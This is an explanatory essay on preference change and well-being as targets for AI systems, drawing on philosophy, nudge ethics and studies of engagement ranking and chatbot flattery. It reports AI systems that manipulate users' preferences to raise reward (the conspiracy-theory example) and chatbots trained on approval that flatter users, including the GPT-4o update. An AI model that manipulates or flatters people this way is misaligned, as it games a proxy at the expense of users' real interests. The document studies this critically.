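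Where there is a lot of spread or muddle, he wanted the AI to leave people's options open rather than guess. The further a prediction goes beyond what people could now understand, the less it should count as a reason for the AI to act, though it could still count as a reason to hold back. If the people we would eventually become would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow now, the AI should not fill our lives with it, but might stop us from destroying all the cheesecake.

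This proposal is more cautious than a rule that satisfies ideal preferences, and it does not assume that fully informed selves will agree. It works well for Fred's boxes, where the only problem is a missing fact. For the philosopher, it amounts to waiting for her decision, which may be the right thing for a powerful machine to do but leaves open which life would be better for her. The unmarried woman, too, has to marry or stay single, and she may ask the machine what each life would be like. Her choice may depend on whether it describes the pleasures of marriage or the regrets first, and the life she chooses will change her preferences.

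## When help changes what people want

If the machine advising the unmarried woman scores points whenever she has something she wants, it can raise its score by helping her get what she wants or by changing her until she wants what she already has. A rule that rewards satisfied preferences counts both as success, and changing her may be much easier.

Parfit gives an extreme case in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, and the desire hurts only if you leave it unmet for an hour. Parfit will supply all the drug you need, so the desire will never hurt, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

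If every satisfied desire makes a life better in proportion to the desire's strength, then an offer to addict you to a harmless drug and supply it every morning is a wonderful one. A desire of strength 8, satisfied daily for forty years, adds about 117,000 units. Parfit thought that hardly anyone would accept. His solution was to consider people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts, even harmless ones. This works as long as the drug doesn't change those preferences, but a stronger drug could also make you want a lifetime of addiction.

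### Wanting only what one can get

People's wants can shrink to fit their circumstances without any drug. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting his wants to what seems available. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox does not notice what he is doing. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options had already shaped them.

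The economist Amartya Sen described a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were generally the more deprived group. Sen argued that people with little hope of improvement learn to be content with very little, so their contentment hides how badly off they are.

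The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government education programme, they did not consider their living conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they were much less content and demanded water, electricity and visits from a health worker. A rule that maximised satisfied preferences would have counted the programme as a harm, at least until they got water. Amartya Sen and Nussbaum preferred to judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. Nussbaum drew up a list of these abilities, which critics can challenge much as they would any other objective list.

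Adjusting to what is available can also be sensible. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) describes a man who badly wants to be taller and would be better off if he could be content with his height. His new preference would fit his options as well as the women's contentment fit theirs, but nobody can make him taller, whereas a government can supply water. To distinguish these cases, a rule would have to take into account what other options a person could have had, as well as what she wants.

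### Is a new desire as good as an old one?

The man who wants to be taller has no way to satisfy his present desire. It is harder to say what someone should do when she could either satisfy a desire or replace it. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, discusses a pilot called Faith, who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests to become one, or take a pill that will permanently make her want to be a pilot instead. Yu simplifies the case by assuming that Faith will pass the tests, that she does not yet want to be a pilot, and that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one.

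Either way, Faith will have one strong desire and will satisfy it. Desire theory therefore seems to imply that she has no self-interested reason to prefer the tests to the pill. Most people would find this absurd. Counting only fully informed preferences does not help because, as Dorsey notes, the pill could change those too.

Dorsey replies by separating how well off Faith would be from what she has reason to do for her own sake. Her reasons come from the things she wants, and one of those is to become an astronaut. The pill would make being a pilot good for her, but taking it is not a response to anything already good for her. He concludes that she has no prudential reason for or against changing her desires in this way, although it would be imprudent to miss the tests.

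Yu objects that people sometimes have reason to change what they want. Someone with no musical talent may want to be a violinist, and face years of poverty and low self-esteem, when he could be a happy and successful engineer. It seems to be in his interest to want to be an engineer instead. Dorsey allows that people might have weak reasons to replace a passing whim, but the violinist's ambition may be more than a whim.

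Yu's own solution is that Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid having a drug change her mind, or to lead a meaningful life. Any of these desires would favour the tests. In Yu's example, Faith's desire for a career has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep her ambition has a strength of 3.

| | Take the tests | Take the pill |
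|---|---|---|
| Career she wants at the time | +5 | +5 |
| Keeping her old ambition | +3 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

The pill could also give her a new desire to have lost her old ambition. If that desire had a strength of 3, the pill would score 5, and she should still take the tests. If it had a strength of 6, both options would score 8. Yu accepts that Faith's own good would then give her no reason to choose one over the other, though she might have other reasons to take the tests, such as self-respect.

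But the new desire could be even stronger. If its strength is 9, the pill scores 11, and Yu's method implies that Faith would be better off taking it. Her other desires make the pill the worse option only if the new desire is weak enough. A helper who could choose how strongly people want things could always make replacing their desires look better than satisfying them.

### Asking people afterwards

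Asking people whether they are glad of the help might catch such abuses. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but not the options themselves, as when a menu lists the healthiest dishes first. It passes the test if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off, provided they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without mistakes.

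This works well for the menu, because someone who wants a long and healthy life before lunch still wants one after it. But L. A. Paul and Sunstein noticed that it can fail when the choice changes people's values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the problem with two people deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers are the values each person would give to the two lives.

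| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either of them stays childless, that person's values do not change. Suppose the government nudges Happy Parent into adopting, and he is delighted afterwards. The nudge passes the test, but the government has steered him away from the life he preferred, knowing that this would change his mind. His approval cannot justify the nudge if the nudge produced it. Otherwise, gratitude could also justify giving people a drug that made them grateful for being drugged.

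Asking people both before and after the nudge is an obvious but incomplete repair. Happy Parent would object beforehand, so the nudge would fail that test. Unhappy Parent, however, would approve both times, because he would slightly prefer being a parent whichever life he led. Yet he would end up with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he values at 120. Bykvist's example of the woman who would rather be single whether or not she married follows the same pattern.

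Pettigrew keeps both questions but answers them with a weighted average of what the person's present and future selves value. If present selves get three-quarters of the weight, then before the decision, adopting scores 99 for Unhappy Parent and staying childless scores 120, so the government should not nudge him. For Happy Parent, adopting scores 38 and staying childless scores 12. Pettigrew concludes that nudging Happy Parent would be legitimate after all, provided he would also favour it afterwards.

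Happy Parent's later self needs only slightly more than a thirtieth of the weight for adopting to score higher at the earlier time. Someone who can make a later self enthusiastic enough can pass this part of the test under almost any weights. Pettigrew adds some protection by letting people ignore a later self whose values they find abhorrent, and by requiring the government to know what weights they use or have strong evidence of the weights they would choose if they thought about it. He thinks a government free to decide these things for its citizens would be abusing its power, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools.

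### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem into the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems. It starts from a Markov decision process, in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. After each action, a reward function gives a score, and the system tries to maximize the expected total.

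An ordinary process of this kind has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ. When the system acts, the probability of each next state of the world and state of mind is

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

The system's action can therefore change the standards by which the person will judge its next action.

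In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. His reward functions are as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob does not want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. The conspiracy theorist Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them, so no plan is best by both versions' standards.

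Suppose the designers score every action by the standards Bob has at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and, once Bob is converted, 100 at each later one, which totals 100*H* − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more, 20 compared with 0. Over three, converting Bob earns more, 100 compared with 30, and the difference grows by 90 with every further step.

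Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once, permanently. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

One defense of the system is that, if these numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This assumes that 100 means the same to both versions of him, which is as doubtful here as it was for Aneri and her police job. Another option is to let ordinary Bob's objection grow with the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and this escalation has no obvious stopping point.

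### Eight ways to keep score

Real-time reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Two more of their examples show how the objectives differ. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he became one. A news reader enjoys clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned and gets less out of everything the site shows her. The table gives the best plan under each objective if all three people start in their ordinary state.

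| Objective | Standards that score each action | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at the time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Their standards at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Their standards at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
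| Natural shifts reward | Standards they would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their standards at the time, if the system does not affect how these develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Their present standards, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
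| Privileged reward | One set of standards that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of standards they could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward relies on the idea that people judge best with hindsight. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, because only the person's final opinion counts. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, since he will then rate it at 100, whereas he would have rated inaction at 10. A chatbot that flatters the person about to rate its answer influences them in a similar but milder way. Under this rule, the system should keep Derek writing unhappily until the last step and then stop, so that he admires poets when he gives the final verdict.

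Initial reward seems safer, since only a person's original standards count and a system gains nothing by changing them. It does leave ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he ever loses interest, it will try to win him back. Derek's initial standards favour a life that he will hate, so the system pushes him into it and ignores his complaints.

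Using the standards people would have developed on their own avoids holding them to the ones they have today. It does not help Derek, who would have kept dreaming of poetry if the system had left him alone. Planning only one step ahead removes the system's incentive to work on changing someone, but the system then cannot predict that clickbait will disillusion the reader. It would also be of little use for anything that takes time to show results, such as teaching.

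Constrained real-time reward leads to sensible advice in all three cases because it forbids the system to alter how people's standards develop. The same ban would apply to a good teacher or therapist, whose job is often to change what people care about. Privileged reward can permit such changes if the designers choose the right standards, perhaps those of an idealised version of the person. But choosing those standards was the problem they hoped the objective would solve, and even standards that seem reasonable can fail. For example, if they choose the standards of the ambitious Derek, the system will still make him a miserable poet.

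### Why the cautious objective so often does nothing

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without having to say which influence is good. ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.) A plan qualifies only if, for every state of mind *θ* that the person could reach,

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing),

where EU_θ is the expected total when the standards of *θ* score every step. The system then picks a qualifying plan that no other qualifying plan improves on by some of these standards without being worse by others.

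By ordinary Bob's standards, showing him a conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing at that step, so any plan that includes one fails, however much the conspiracy theorist would enjoy it. Doing nothing always qualifies, because it cannot be worse than itself. Any other plan must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person Bob could become. A system that could change someone in many ways over many years would have to satisfy many possible people, some with very strange standards, any one of whom could rule out a plan.

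This caution looks less attractive in the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want to do now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, so under ParetoUD the trainer should not nudge her. In some settings, it is also unclear what doing nothing would mean. A news site, for example, has to show its readers something.

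ParetoUD does sometimes recommend intervening. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, which means that no version of Charlie, applying the same standards throughout, would rather the system had left him alone. Yet by his standards at the time, his score falls from −1 to −5, because he worries more and still misses his target. Like Unhappy Parent, he ends up less satisfied with a life he prefers to the alternative.

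Carroll and colleagues compare eight proposals using a few small, invented examples with payoffs they chose. Their comparison does not rule out an objective that works. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's standards will change, so real systems would face further difficulties.

Bob and Diana provide a more general reason for doubt. Their numbers are identical, so any objective that depends only on those numbers has to treat them alike. If you think the system should leave Bob alone but get Diana off her sofa, the objective needs more information, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could supply everything relevant for every situation, but point out that people often help each other acceptably without settling which preferences should count.

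### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take it for granted that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. A system would still try to improve people's lives, but only with plans that stay within these limits:

- It should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
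- The person should not look back on the result with too much dissatisfaction.
- It should not move their preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make them more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences.
- The less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on factual mistakes separates Bob's case from Diana's. Showing Bob the conspiracy theories breaks the limit if they are false, while encouraging Diana to exercise does not require deceiving her. Asking people to look back is less useful on its own because, like Thaler and Sunstein's test, it relies on the standards they have at the end. A system could also reduce inner conflict by talking someone out of a difficult ambition.

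To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at each step with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap the gap at every step and also cap the sum of the gaps. The cap on each gap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it allows a sudden shift if the shift is small enough. The cap on the sum counts a lasting change repeatedly. If a tutor permanently raises a pupil's interest in mathematics by 5 points, the total grows by 5 every week and reaches a cap of 100 after twenty weeks, although the pupil changed only once. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which would help here, but somebody then has to decide what counts as a normal amount of influence in every other part of life.

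They leave the baseline, the sizes of the caps and the method of measuring preferences for later work. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. That baseline would, for example, treat the Andhra Pradesh women's contentment without clean water as the state to preserve.

A system can also do harm by holding people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and draw them back towards the values they used to have. Meanwhile, the values best suited to life in their society keep changing. In the simplest version, with one person and steady change, the person ends up behind by

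*v* (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*),

where *v* is how far the best-suited values move at each step, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience. With their usual settings of 0.1 for *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, a person whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. If the assistant with a pull of 0.1 updated its picture five times as quickly, the lag would fall from 40 steps to 24.

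In another simulation, conditions changed suddenly. People with a weak pull from their assistants soon recovered, but those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted for the rest of the run. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because the assistants still matched their outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change.

The simulations involved no real people, so they show what would happen if assistants exerted such a pull, not how strong the pull is in practice. The model also treats fitting in with one's society as a benefit, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. An assistant that quickly adopted each new set of values would hold people back less, but it would offer Bob little resistance if he started to believe conspiracy theories.

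## AI systems trained on approval and engagement

Hundreds of millions of people use software that companies have trained on users' reactions. A company can't observe whether its product makes someone's life better, so it measures something easier. For a feed of posts or videos, it usually measures engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or watching to the end. For a chatbot, it measures approval, meaning which of two replies people prefer or whether they click a thumbs-up. Both are proxies for what is good for the user, and Goodhart's law suggests that they will become worse proxies once companies train systems to increase them.

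### Ranking a feed by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would respond to each one in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This method treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see a tweet, although the user may linger on it because it makes them furious.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's choices with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timelines. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked the person about each tweet. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the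 newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

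Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their tweets. Yet the people in this study wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, but it did worst on political tweets, where the ranking also favoured angry authors most.

An alternative is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. The new selection contained less anger and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that lacked this hostility, they greatly reduced it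 without narrowing the range of opinion.

The study covers a single moment. Its simulated feed could draw on very few tweets, and the engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. Their own results are stronger evidence that engagement differs from what people say they want than that it does them lasting harm.

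### How approval enters a chatbot's training

To train a chatbot on approval, companies show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. A second model then learns to give each reply a score *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, the flattering reply will score about 0.4 higher. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies. The scores reflect how good each reply seemed to someone who had just read it, and contain no information about what later happened to the person who asked.

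Companies usually combine approval with other scores, such as whether a reply is accurate and safe, so which reply scores highest can depend on the weights. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6, if quality has 80 per cent of the weight, but the flattering reply does, by 7.2 to 6.8, if quality has only 60 per cent.

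Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

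The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially thought that together they had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

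Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company released it. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time. It promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. Its account does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data rather than the other changes.

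### What flattery does to a quarrel

OpenAI's update was an extreme case of a common problem that researchers call "sycophancy", meaning excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where other forum members thought the poster had behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

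Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, half with a flattering one and half with a critical one. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing how they behaved. The effects were two to three times as large when another group read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. Telling people whether the advice came from a human or an AI did not clearly change its effect on their judgement. People also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again, so a company that trained on those ratings would get more flattery.

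Comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. The critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Someone who has just been told that may offer an apology she would not otherwise have considered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral replies instead. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

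Cheng's experiments also measured people's judgements and intentions, not their well-being. A man who never apologises may be happy, while the person he has wronged may suffer most of the harm. A chatbot that served only its user's happiness might therefore have no reason to encourage him to apologise.

### Taking advice without feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured well-being. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per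 cent followed the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups scored the same. People who had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, but this was just as true of suggestions about hobbies. Those who were ready to change something may already have been improving.

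A company that counted how often people took its chatbot's advice would have recorded a success. Still, the study does not show that the advice was worthless. Both groups talked to an AI, so the study did not measure how either would have done with a friend or with no conversation. One conversation is also a small event in anyone's life, and advice about changing careers could take more than three weeks to help.

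Longer trials have had similar results. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood and enjoyed the conversations more. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral chatbot group was (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. Their general mood was no different, so a rule based only on mood would not have accounted for the change.

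A chatbot can also become less enjoyable as people grow more attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions that acted like a friend and versions that acted distant. On a 100-point scale, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people with the friendlier versions became increasingly sad when their conversations ended, and the gap in sadness between them and the other participants widened.

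Kirk and colleagues compare this to the separation of wanting and liking in addiction research. People also miss their friends, so sadness at a parting is not a bad sign in itself. In this trial, however, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and a month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. A company that compared the versions after a single session would have overestimated how much people would like the friendly ones later.

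### A mode for long-term well-being

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Approval would remain the target for tasks like writing code, where people can quickly see whether a reply is good. In the new mode, a user could choose a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with her or a "coach" that challenges her. If the chatbot disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, based on her own goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it.

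One of their examples is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer, and most raters would probably like it. But if the assistant repeats it for weeks, it could keep the person from facing the truth. A rater who sees one reply at a time cannot penalise this, so training has to use information about how things turned out.

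Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get it, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. The second is to train a model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how things will turn out. The third is to follow up with people and compare whole conversations by whether they led to regret or to greater clarity.

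The second method would help divide the credit for a good outcome among many replies. Each reply is credited with the change in the predicted outcome that follows it. If the prediction is 5 out of 10 at the start, 4 after the first reply and 7 after the second, the first reply gets −1 and the second gets +3, which add up to the total change. A pleasant reply gets no credit unless it improves the expected outcome. The method does not make the predictions accurate, and someone still has to decide which outcome to predict.

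### Was it the conversation?

Many other things affect people's well-being in the weeks after they talk to a chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an AI app designed to improve students' well-being. Students with the app had better moods than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. This is encouraging evidence that an AI system designed to improve well-being can do so. But loneliness fell in the control group too, probably because students were making friends. If the researchers had surveyed only the app's users, they might have credited the app with the whole improvement.

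Familiarity can be misleading in the same way. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations or information from a questionnaire, and others had no information about the person. Whichever version people had, repeated use was the main reason for changes in how competent and useful they found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. A company that added memory to its chatbot and then asked users how they felt might wrongly conclude that the memory had made them feel closer to it.

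Random assignment solves this problem when a company compares two versions of a model. If the versions differ in their effect on well-being by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 6,300 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that trial, but it could not run one for every reply, and training depends on scores for particular replies. Later well-being is therefore more practical as a test for new versions than as a training signal. Anderson and colleagues also suggest starting with evaluation, and using the follow-ups for training only where researchers have validated them.

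Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys may get few and biased answers and could threaten people's privacy. They suggest measures such as life satisfaction and reduced regret, but a chatbot could improve these by lowering people's standards or changing what they care about. Happy Parent, for instance, had no regrets after adoption changed his values.

### Good outcomes and honest advice

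Training on outcomes could also reward lies. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that patients may be more likely to keep taking a medicine if a chatbot overstates how well it works, and that a runner may train harder if the chatbot exaggerates her chances. A system that learned only from results could not distinguish a beneficial lie from good advice. Kazeev and Phan would therefore forbid dishonesty whatever good it might do. This would rule out false claims about the medicine, but the chatbot could still choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, much as an honest doctor does, and those choices could greatly influence people.

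Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional, its aims public and its advice easy to overrule. They concede that default settings and labels can still influence people. An optional mode may also fail to reach many of the people it could help. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

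Clear labels might change some of these choices. A woman who knows she tends to seek reassurance might choose the coach on a calm day, much as the woman with the sore knee planned a week ahead to rest it. But if she can leave the mode whenever she likes, she may switch to a more agreeable chatbot during a quarrel, just when the coach would be most useful. If the company stops her from leaving, it puts its own judgement of what is good for her above her present wishes.

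## Aims that leave the goals open to revision

A company that offers a chatbot as a coach has to judge what is good for the people who use it. Helpers could avoid much of this judging by giving people things that are useful in almost any life, or by focusing on relieving misery, which nearly everyone wants to escape. They could also learn each person's goals over time, or follow standards of good help without aiming at a particular result.

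### Resources for many kinds of life

John Rawls, who imagined the mathematician counting blades of grass, proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should share out all-purpose resources. He asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their position in society or what they would want from life. A woman in this situation would ask for "primary goods", which Rawls thought every rational person wants and which include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. She would not ask for more churches or concert halls, because she might turn out to be neither religious nor musical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls argued that people would choose to guarantee everyone basic liberties and a minimum of all-purpose means, so that they could pursue many different ideas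 of a good life.

Rawls was writing about justice in a society's main institutions, not about making one person happy, but his approach avoids some of the trouble with fixed targets. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen points out that a government trying to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give extra money to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer. A government that shares out primary goods avoids this because it doesn't count satisfaction. For the same reason, it gains nothing by changing what people want. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories might make him easier to satisfy, but it would not add to his income or his liberties.

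Sen objects that people need different amounts of the same goods. He imagines a man whose disability makes it harder for him to turn money into satisfaction. The man is unhappy in one version of the story, but in another his cheerful temperament makes him as content as anyone else. The table shows how much income he would get under four rules.

| Rule for dividing income | If he is unhappy | If he is cheerful |
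|---|---|---|
| Maximise total satisfaction | Less than others | Less than others |
| Help the least satisfied first | Extra | Nothing extra |
| Help those with the fewest primary goods first | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Make sure everyone can do certain basic things | Extra | Extra |

The first rule gives him less because the same money would produce more satisfaction for somebody else. If you think he should have help getting around no matter how cheerful he is, only the last rule leads to the right result. Sen called Rawls's focus on goods a kind of "fetishism", since goods matter because of what they do for people.

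### What people are able to do

Sen and Nussbaum's approach grew out of this objection. They judge lives by what people are able to do and be, and call each real opportunity a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. A bicycle gives a person more mobility if she has learned to ride, her neighbours accept women on bicycles and the roads are decent.

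Sen and Nussbaum usually want governments to provide opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. A rule based on calories would treat them alike, while a rule based on capabilities would help the starving person and leave the other alone. Providing the opportunity isn't enough for babies or people with advanced dementia, who can't make use of the choice, so a helper has to aim at good nutrition itself.

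Opportunities also have to be available together. A poor single parent may be able to take a job that feeds her family or stay at home to look after her children, but not both. Someone using a checklist to assess her opportunities one at a time would record that she has both.

### Who writes the list

Nussbaum's list has ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. She keeps the list abstract so that each country can work out the details, and regards it as open to revision.

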